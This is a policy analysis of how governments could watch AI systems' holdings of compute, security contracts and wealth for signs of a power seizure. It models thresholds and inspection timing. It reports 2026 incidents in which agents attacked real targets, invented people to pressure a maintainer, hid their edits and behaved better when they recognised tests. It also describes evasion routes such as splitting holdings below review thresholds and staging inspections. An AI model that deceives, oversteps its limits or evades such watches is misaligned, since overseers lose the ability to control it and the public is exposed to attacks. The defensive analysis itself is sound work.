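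In the running example, the government's force was 100. If an AI system directs 20 of those 100 units and turns them against the government, it has 20 units against the government's 80. Its chance of success is then about 0.06, the same as it would get from 250 units of wealth. The 20 units of security systems have a weight of 2, so they would add 40 to its usable force. If it has those too, it has 60 against the government's 80, and its chance rises to 0.36.

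Bad advice could raise the AI system's chance even more, from 0.36 to 0.69 if it persuades half of the remaining 80 units to stay in barracks. In 2026 hardly any army has units that an AI system could take over without their crews' cooperation, but a great many officers already use AI tools that could give such advice.

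## Setting up a watch on dangerous holdings

Anyone watching for dangerous holdings would have to list what AI systems control, trace that control through companies and contracts, score each holding, set thresholds, choose how often to check, and decide who receives the alarm. Two hypothetical firms illustrate this work. In both, people sign the contracts, but an AI system makes nearly all the decisions. One is an index firm that invests $60 billion for savers by buying shares in thousands of companies in proportion to their size. The other is a monitoring firm that has only $1 billion but watches the computer networks of several electricity and water utilities for signs of attack.

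### Listing what AI systems control

Each entry in the list should name a holding, the AI system that operates it, the people who can overrule that system and the people who depend on the service. No government is known to keep such a list for its whole economy, so the guard would have to start from records that officials collect for other purposes.

The index firm is easy to find because large investment managers in the United States report most of their American shareholdings to the financial regulator within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the reports are public. The monitoring firm is harder to find because a utility's security contract is usually confidential. The closest thing to a useful model is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including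 the subcontractors behind important services. A similar register for utilities would include the monitoring firm, but it would need an extra column for the AI system that does the monitoring.

Many organisations couldn't fill in that column. *AI Identity* (2026) cites an analysis in which software accounts outnumbered human accounts by 144 to 1. Only 21.9% of organisations give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks independently) their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key and one of them changes a setting at a pumping station, the log shows that the key was used to make the change, but not which agent used it.

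The EU's AI Act also provides for a register of high-risk AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the register doesn't cover agents outside the act's high-risk categories, probably the majority of agents. The monitoring firm's system could easily be left out, because the categories include safety components for power and water supplies, but the act's preamble excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

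### What AI developers disclose

AI developers could help with the list, because they know who pays for their models, but the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) require them to report incidents rather than customers. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code gives them two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A security contract that an AI system performs well is not an incident, so neither law would bring the monitoring firm to anyone's attention.

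Even accidents often come to light late. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued the company in November under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

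The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and no court has tested the allegations. But if an attorney general with subpoena powers can spend two months arguing over known incidents, whoever watches an AI system's holdings shouldn't count on quick answers about ordinary contracts.

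Some companies now let outsiders work inside them. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The access excludes customer data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic has good reason to protect its customers, but METR would need their data to see that a utility had put Claude in charge of its network.

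OpenAI signed up four groups of assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which include examining a large training run and testing whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the research group Apollo will assess, among other claims, OpenAI's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The four groups can see less than METR can at Anthropic. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher says that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages.

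Such evaluators could still notice that an AI system had come to direct much of the developer's own compute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that power could build up undetected inside AI companies. It recommends that companies share information about their most advanced systems' abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies before using those systems internally. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these measures covers what a customer's copy of the model controls.

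The same is true of the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

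*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on outside verifiers without binding federal safety standards. None had become law by 4 December. All three focus on what a model can do, so a model could pass every test and then gradually acquire a dangerous position through a series of contracts.

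### Tracing control through owners

Once the guard has found the monitoring firm, it has to trace the firm's chains of owners and operators. The firm may belong to a holding company that belongs to a fund, while the AI system that runs it may come from a developer that rents its computers from somebody else. Governments keep far better records of owners than of operators.

Britain's company register names anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or has significant influence over it in some other way. A 2021 US law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US. The EU's top court ended the general public's right to search such registers in 2022, on privacy grounds, though officials can still use them. All these registers trace control only as far as a human, even one who approves whatever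 an AI system proposes.

Investment screening adds a review of the buyer. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block them. It handled 347 deals in 2025. It also looks for unreported deals. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* says that the committee identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened 62 official inquiries and told nine parties to file. A watch on AI holdings would need to narrow its cases in a similar way, because it would have far more contracts than its investigators could read.

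The EU adopted a revised screening regulation in June 2026 that will require member states, from January 2028, to screen foreign investments in a minimum list of sectors, including defence goods, AI, energy, transport and the running of elections. The first review may take up to 45 days, and officials must treat opaque ownership as a risk factor (Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026)). The revised rules extend to investors based in the EU if someone outside it ultimately controls them, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). Officials will therefore trace control through several layers of companies, but only to find out whether the ultimate controller is foreign.

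Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is broader. It covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, and buyers must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields. Ministers can also review a deal that lets someone direct how an asset is used, even if its owner stays the same. The first deal they blocked, in 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. This law comes closest of the screening laws to covering working control. But parties don't have to report deals over the use of an asset, so ministers would first have to find out that an AI system was involved.

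American rules on defence contractors also cover more than shareholdings. A company that wants access to classified work has to declare foreign shareholders with 5% or more, and any foreign directors, debts, income and contracts. If a foreign owner has too much influence, the Defense Department can require a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with security clearances vote the owner's shares. The owner still receives the profits but gives up most of the control. A government could adapt this to AI by requiring named people to hold the authority to change a defence supplier's software, even if an AI system ran the rest of the business.

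These rules share a large gap because officials seldom ask which AI system operates an asset. They ask who owns it and, outside Britain, whether the owner is foreign. If Americans own the monitoring firm, CFIUS has no reason to look at it. Screening also begins with a transaction, and the monitoring firm grew by winning customers rather than buying anything. Baker McKenzie notes that the EU regulation doesn't even oblige member states to screen certain investments in which a foreigner builds a new business instead of buying one.

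### Tracing chips

The United States came close to a general register of large compute in 2023, when an order by President Biden required anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. A cluster that powerful would need about 50,000 H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A rule of 16 November 2026 is far more sensitive but covers fewer users. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule doesn't apply to an American company's use of chips in the United States. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times the threshold amount of compute at the end of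 2025. Some American companies must report every month on chips they receive in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

The rule's customer checks are its most useful feature for monitoring. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres abroad must check who directly or indirectly controls their customers. The supplier must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything. A government could add a question to these checks about which AI system decides what the rented chips do.

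Congress may soon require tracking of the chips themselves. By early December its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would cover advanced chips sent abroad, to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The draft allows inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. An industry group called the requirements potentially infeasible, but a congressman who supports the bill said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since said that it will require some customers outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors. A guard would then know where those chips were, but not what was running on them, and chips that stayed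 in the United States would send no signal.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Several proposals would record the operator directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI's actions and the people responsible for them, and compares it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. The link is hard to establish when one agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates part of the job to a third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that each agent carry a unique identifier and credentials that cover only specified tasks, expire after a set time and can't pass from one agent to another.

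An identifier shows who sent an agent, but a guard also needs to know what the agent runs. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that comes closer to providing this information. It would create a register, modelled on company law, listing each agent's function, the party responsible for it, the data it can use and its degree of autonomy. Deployers would gain legal protections by registering their agents, which gives honest firms a reason to sign up. A system preparing to seize control might also sign up, since its holdings are lawful and staying off the register would look odd.

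*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint of a model's weights can't identify a single agent, because every copy of the model has the same one. This is a serious problem for a court that wants to know which agent caused an accident, but it partly helps a guard who is adding up holdings, since copies with a shared hidden flaw might all misbehave together. The register should therefore record both the agent and the model.

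These are still mostly proposals in late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether such identifiers would work on a large scale. *AI Identity* found no American federal law on the subject and no technical standard that covers the whole chain from a person to the last agent acting for them.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House introduced in September, would direct the government's standards institute to write standards for finding, verifying and monitoring agents on an organisation's network. One of the sponsors compared it to putting a licence plate on a car, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. A licence plate is useful because police can look it up in a central register. The bill would help a water company find the agents on its own network, but nobody would necessarily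 learn that nine other water companies had the same agent.

### Scoring the two firms

The guard now asks the five questions about each firm. Suppose the utilities let the monitoring firm's software disconnect any machine that looks infected, without waiting for approval.

| | Index firm | Monitoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Months, since it has to sell shares and buy something else | Minutes |
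| Human links | Brokers, sellers and everyone it hires | Few |
| Replacement time | Days, because other managers offer nearly the same fund | Weeks |
| Removal time | Days for a freeze | Days or weeks, because its software is on every customer's machines |
| Denial or command | Weak denial | Denial |
| Usable force | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 10 × 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 20.1 |

In the last row, each billion dollars counts as one unit of wealth, with the weight of 0.1 used earlier, and the utilities' networks count as ten units of security systems, with a weight of 2. All these figures are invented. Against a defender with a force of 100, the index firm has a 0.004 chance of success. The monitoring firm, with a sixtieth of the money, has a 0.04 chance, which makes it ten times as dangerous.

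That result depends heavily on what the contracts allow. If the monitoring firm could only send alerts to the utilities' own staff, a weight of 0.2 might be fairer, and its usable force would fall to 2.1, below the index firm's. So the guard has to read the contracts, or at least the clauses on what the software may do without a person's approval. If the register listed only suppliers' names, the firm would get the same score in both cases.

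The calculation overstates the danger from the index firm, because it assumes that the AI system could spend all $60 billion on a seizure. The money belongs to savers, who expect it to follow a published index, and any other purchase would stand out. The simple weight gives absurd results for the largest funds. A manager with $10 trillion would have a usable force of 1,000, ten times the defender's. The guard should count only the money that the system could divert before a bank, an auditor or a client stopped it.

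### Setting the thresholds

The earlier comparison of costs and benefits suggests where to put the alarm. An agent with a poor lawful alternative gained from an attempt once its chance of success exceeded 0.15. Against a force of 100, this requires a usable force of 42:

A = 100 × √(0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 42

A guard can't see how good an agent's alternative is, so it is safer to assume a poor one. The weights could also be wrong by a factor of four, so it is sensible to start reviews at 10, well before the alarm at 42. The index firm, at 6, is below the review threshold and would reach it only with $100 billion. The monitoring firm, at 20.1, gets a review but doesn't set off the alarm. A reviewer would read its contracts, find out who could overrule the software and perhaps ask the utilities to keep a second supplier connected.

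Suppose a logistics company rents 18 units of compute and lets the same AI system decide what runs on them. With a weight of 0.5, the compute gives a usable force of 9, just below the level that triggers a review. Adding the monitoring firm's 20.1 brings the total to 29.1, well below the alarm level. But compute and security systems increase each other's effect. With the earlier value of k, 0.1, this adds 0.1 × 10 × 18 = 18, for a total of 47.1 and a chance of success of 0.18. The alarm should go off, even though neither company would have triggered it alone and they may have no common owner.

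The threshold for combinations therefore has to apply to everything that one AI system directs, so the guard must decide which copies of a model count as one system. Adding up every copy would keep popular models far above the threshold all the time and make the alarm useless, but treating every copy as separate would make the logistics company and the monitoring firm look unrelated. A reasonable compromise is to count copies together for the alarm if they share instructions, memory or an operator, and to keep a separate list of how much each model runs in total, so officials can see where a single hidden flaw could do the most damage.

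### How often to check

If a holder begins to prepare just after an inspection, the guard won't notice until the next one. There is time to act only if

I < T − H − M

where I is the interval between checks, T is the time the holder needs to prepare and convert, H is the time officials need to confirm the alarm, and M is the removal time. Suppose the index firm would need a year to turn its money into force, officials would need 30 days to confirm an alarm, and a freeze would take 10. Any interval below 325 days works, so the quarterly reports that investment managers already file are frequent enough.

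Nuclear inspectors follow the same logic. They aim to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, three months for those materials in spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. But the monitoring firm could convert its holding in minutes, which makes the right-hand side negative, so regular inspections can't catch the conversion. For holdings like this, the safeguard has to be a review of changes before they take effect. The firm would give notice before it took on another utility, gained permission to act without approval or switched to a different AI model.

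A watch also has to keep running. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements with investors, but it made only 40 site visits that year, about half as many as the year before (National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*). At that rate, each agreement would get a visit about once every six years on average. Lapses in government funding also suspended the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days, and because such lapses are public, anyone who meant to misuse a holding could know about them.

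Inspections should also be hard to predict. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections would let a company move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

### Who receives the alarm

In the United States, it is unclear who would receive an alarm about the combination in the example. The Treasury leads CFIUS, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, the Defense Department clears its own contractors, and state commissions regulate most utilities. Each could find the part it oversees acceptable. A single office should therefore keep the scores, and the proposed regulator in the Commerce Department would be a natural place for that office if Congress gave the regulator the task.

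The office also needs people who can act. For the monitoring firm, this means an official at each utility who can remove the software and technicians who can watch the network afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut down those systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could speed up removal, but a utility that lost its security software without a substitute would be open to other attackers.

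Whoever receives an alarm about a holding should not depend on that holding. A ministry that values a supplier, as the Defense Department valued xAI, has a reason to explain the alarm away. Sending it also to a second recipient outside the executive, such as a legislative committee, would make that harder. The alarm should not travel over a network that the monitoring firm watches.

### Costs to lawful owners

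Nearly every firm on the list would be innocent, and the watch would burden all of them, most obviously through delay. If the monitoring firm had to wait 45 days before taking on a utility, as a foreign investor in the EU may have to, a utility under attack would go unprotected for six weeks. It would be better to let the firm start at once with permission only to send alerts, which gives it a low score, and to grant the power to disconnect machines after the review.

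Governments also reduce delay by speeding up reviews for applicants they trust. CFIUS has begun testing a faster track for investors with good records and favourable nationalities (Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025*). This is reasonable for foreign investors, whose governments rarely change sides suddenly. It suits AI systems less well, because a patient system with hostile aims would also try to build a good record.

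A complete list of which software protects which utility, and what it may do without approval, should be kept private. Criminals and foreign spies could exploit it, and a competitor could use it to poach customers. The EU plans to keep its database of screened investments out of public view. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's team at the company learns. Anthropic still withholds details of its models' architecture, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

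The greatest danger is that the office running the watch uses the list against rivals. An official who could label a firm a potential tool for seizing power would have a stronger weapon than the supply-chain label the Defense Department gave Anthropic, and a score based on secret evidence would be hard to challenge. The revised EU regulation has some useful protections. Investors have a right to be heard before a refusal, to receive reasons and to go to court, and officials must consider milder conditions before they block or undo a deal. A watch on AI holdings could add to these protections by publishing the weights used in its scoring, so that a firm could calculate its own score and show where the office had made a mistake.

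The office would probably need AI to read so many contracts. That AI system would have more information about the country's weak points than almost anyone, and it could hide a dangerous holding by giving it a low score. The system therefore belongs on the office's watch list too, and a different model and a few human readers should check its work.

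## Whether a watch would give warning in time

A watch on AI systems' holdings gives useful warning only if it detects preparations for a seizure, officials can believe the alarm, and they still have time to act. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. A 1972 document, the basis for their agreements with individual countries, called for "timely detection" without defining it. An advisory group then spent several years setting numbers for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how likely they are to raise a false alarm (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). Nobody has such numbers for a watch on AI systems, but several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence.

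### What monitors missed in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hard cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

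The agent hid what it was doing, although it was trying to finish the exercise and nothing suggests that it wanted power. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. A guard should therefore keep records where the watched system can't edit them, and shouldn't assume that agents in separate firms will stay separate.

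This went on from 25 to 28 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Once staff noticed, they stopped every run within an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the year's incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

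Anthropic took much longer, about seven months, to notice one of its own incidents. In September it assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises that should have had no internet access. One happened in January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had left out the set of transcripts that contained it. The delay occurred even though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

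The company also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Someone watching an AI-run firm should therefore pay more attention to what the firm buys and changes than to the reasons it gives, since an AI system can easily write a plausible business case.

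### Models that recognise a test

A guard could also test an AI system by giving it what looks like a chance to misuse a holding, which is more reliable than asking it what it would do. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, edited to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the attack rate, and that the model would agree an attack was harmful and then attack anyway. In its own incident, Anthropic found that the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

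Newer Claude models did better. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behavior elsewhere is hard to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through training or because they noticed the test. In September, by contrast, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

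If a hostile system can recognise most tests, the guard learns very little from a pass. Suppose it behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises and fails the other 10%, while a harmless system fails 1%. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is hostile by ten, but a pass lowers them by only about 9%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

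The invented 1% may understate how often harmless systems fail. In July 2026 AISI found that every model in its analysis of cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes complaints that tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) often rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. In one well-known case, researchers closed off a model's harmless options one by one until it attempted blackmail. If harmless systems also fail 10% of the drills, the guard learns nothing from a failure. The guard therefore needs results from the same drill on many systems to know how often an ordinary one fails.

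Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the July exercise from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Knowing which model runs a firm could help a guard decide which firms to examine first.

### Ways around the watch

An AI system that knew about the watch could try to prepare where nobody was looking. It could probably also learn much about the watchers. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide from it where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

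The simplest evasion is to spread holdings over many firms. In the earlier example, officials started a review when a firm's usable force reached 10 and raised the alarm at 42. A system with a usable force of 45 could put 9 in each of five firms without triggering a review. Counting agents that share instructions as one helps only if somebody finds the connection. But the agents may have to communicate to act together, and messages leave traces, as they did in AISI's exercise.

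An AI system might also prepare by persuading an official to relax a rule or paying a contractor to store equipment, and neither would appear in a register of contracts. However, the people involved can report what they have seen. Cochran thinks a country with a declared plant for separating plutonium could divert some of it with little risk of detection "absent an informer". Giving employees a safe way to report odd instructions might expose more plots than another database would.

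A third possibility is a route that needs no asset on the list, such as giving army officers false advice through a cheap planning tool. The guard can add planning tools to the list, but each addition brings additional honest firms under the watch.

Inspectors can be fooled. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a country might hide missing nuclear material, including borrowing some from another site during the inspection and replacing fuel with dummies. An AI-run firm could similarly bring back its human night shift for the week of the visit. Inspectors who read several months of payroll records would be harder to fool.

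### Why most alarms would be false

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if someone is preparing a seizure than if nobody is. The base rate is the share of watched firms that are preparing one. In an invented example, a guard watches 10,000 AI-run firms, and 10 of them are preparing a seizure. One indicator flags 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The indicator gives 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. The guard can improve this by waiting until a firm triggers two or three independent indicators with the same error rates:

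| Indicators required | Plots flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

Before any alarm, the odds that a firm is preparing a seizure are about 1 to 999. Each indicator multiplies those odds by 0.8 / 0.05, or 16, so two indicators multiply them by 256 and three by 4,096. But requiring more indicators also means missing more plots, and requiring three means missing almost half of them.

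The table's figures hold only if honest firms trigger the indicators independently, which is doubtful because ordinary business success can trigger several at once. A security company that doubles in size may rent more computers, win contracts with utilities and automate its night shift in the same year. If half of the honest firms that trigger the first indicator also trigger the second, about 250 false alarms remain and only 2.5% of alarms are real, so the second indicator adds very little. The signs of a plot are probably linked too, since a firm careful enough to hide one would try to hide the other. Indicators from unrelated sources, such as contract records and employees' reports, are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

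In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts. The search was still worthwhile, because a machine can read a transcript with little effort and without harming any honest business. Reviewing a firm takes much more effort. If each alarm in the first row took one official 30 working days to check, the guard would need about 70 people for a year.

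A 1.6% chance of a plot is far too low to justify closing a firm, but it could justify a phone call or a closer look at a contract. If a response would certainly stop a real plot, it is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is more than about 63 times the harm it does to the firm. Mild responses can easily meet that test when a holding could be used to cut off a city's water.

Nobody knows the base rate of plots, and it may be zero. If there were one plot among 10,000 firms, fewer than 0.2% of the alarms from a single indicator would be real. The rate could also change suddenly. If 4,000 of the firms used copies of the same model, an update that gave it a hidden aim could make them all dangerous at once. The guard should therefore review the indicators after every major update.

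### Capability and intention

A guard can learn from a list of holdings what an AI system could do, but not what it intends to do. The monitoring firm in the earlier example could have won its contracts because it was good at stopping attacks. A harmless AI system that served its customers well would acquire much the same assets as one that was preparing to seize control. If both types are equally likely to hold a grid contract, the contract doesn't change the odds that a system is hostile, although it increases the harm a hostile one could do.

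Testing the AI system itself runs into the same difficulty. AISI noted in November 2025 that testing a model's alignment, or whether it would misbehave if it had the chance, is a much harder scientific problem than testing its capabilities.

A firm's intentions are easier to infer when it gives something up to increase its coercive reach. Suppose the monitoring firm pays a utility $20 million for the right to disconnect machines without approval, and expects to earn only $5 million from the contract. A reviewer can ask what the other $15 million is for. Honest firms also accept losses to win customers, but they can usually explain how they expect to recover the money, and they would accept similar losses on contracts with no coercive use.

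Resistance to second suppliers is harder to interpret, since almost any business would prefer to be the only supplier. It becomes more suspicious if the firm offers a large discount to keep out a backup that would take none of its revenue. A reviewer can judge staff cuts in the same way. Companies usually cut jobs to save money, so they tend to start with expensive ones. If the firm keeps a large sales department but cuts the one engineer who can switch off its software at night, it saves very little and removes someone who could refuse an order.

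A patient AI system could avoid all these signs by accepting only profitable contracts, which would make it look like a successful honest firm. This would slow it down, since it would have to pass up some useful but unprofitable holdings. But the only thing left to watch would be the size and type of its holdings.

### Warnings before wars

Military intelligence officers have long had to infer an opponent's intentions from its actions. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in December 1941, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which was everything else. For example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu exactly where ships lay in the harbour, but it also asked about ships in other ports, and it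 was obvious only after the attack which request mattered.

On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a radar crew in Hawaii detected the Japanese planes nearly an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the crew's call assumed the planes were American bombers due from California. The commander of the army in Hawaii had received a warning of possible war ten days earlier, but he prepared for sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to hit from the air. Anyone who raises an alarm about an AI-run firm should therefore specify what the firm might do, because a utility that expects data theft will prepare differently from one that expects a shutdown.

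In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive warnings rather than the people who collect the information. He also doubted that reforms could solve the problem, because a more sensitive warning system raises more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore its warnings. In May 1973, Israel feared an Egyptian attack and partly mobilised its army at considerable expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops gathered again that autumn, Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until a few hours before it began. Officials would very quickly learn to ignore a watch that raised 500 false alarms for every 8 real ones.

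Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst for decades, developed a more systematic method. *Anticipating Surprise*, which she wrote in the 1970s, describes how analysts list the steps an opponent would probably take before a war, then watch for them. She warned against simply counting the steps, because some are ambiguous and others are hard to explain without a war. Before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, it called up reservists and took civilian lorries from the harvest, officially for an exercise. A country gives up lorries at harvest time only for something important. For the same reason, a loss-making contract is better evidence of a firm's plans than a profitable one.

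Grabo could base her lists on how armies had prepared for past wars. Nobody has observed an AI system preparing a seizure, so any list of its steps is partly a guess. A guard can measure how often honest firms trigger an indicator by testing it on a sample of them. But the guard has no sample of plotting firms, so it can't measure the 80% detection rate in the example.

### How well statistics predict coups

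Researchers who forecast coups have a much larger record to learn from, but coup attempts are still rare. Powell and Thyne counted 475 between 1950 and 2017, or about seven a year worldwide.

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, covered civil wars, collapses of democracy and some coups. Their model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. That is impressive for a model with only a few variables, but such events are rare, which limits its use as an alarm. Suppose 4 of 160 countries had a coup attempt in a given year, and a model correctly classified 80% of the countries that had one and 80% of those that didn't. It would flag about 3 of the 4, along with about 31 countries that had no attempt, so about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

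A foreign ministry can use such a forecast to decide where to send more analysts, but not to identify which colonel will attempt a coup or in which week. Reviewers could probably use a score for AI-run firms in the same way, to decide which firms to spend time on, but few officials would act against a firm because of its score alone.

### Alarms that come too late

Even a correct alarm is useless if officials have no time left to respond. The IAEA's detection goals range from one month for separated plutonium to a year for low enriched uranium. Cochran argued in 2005 that these goals are too slow. The agency itself estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes 7–10 days. He checks this against the Hiroshima bomb, whose last uranium parts Los Alamos apparently made in nine days or less. Inspectors who met the one-month goal could therefore arrive about three weeks after the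 parts were finished.

More frequent inspections wouldn't solve the problem. Ten days is also too short for diplomacy, and Cochran doubts that the agency's staff could finish their report to its board in that time, let alone that the board could report to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency lacks resources and member states resist.

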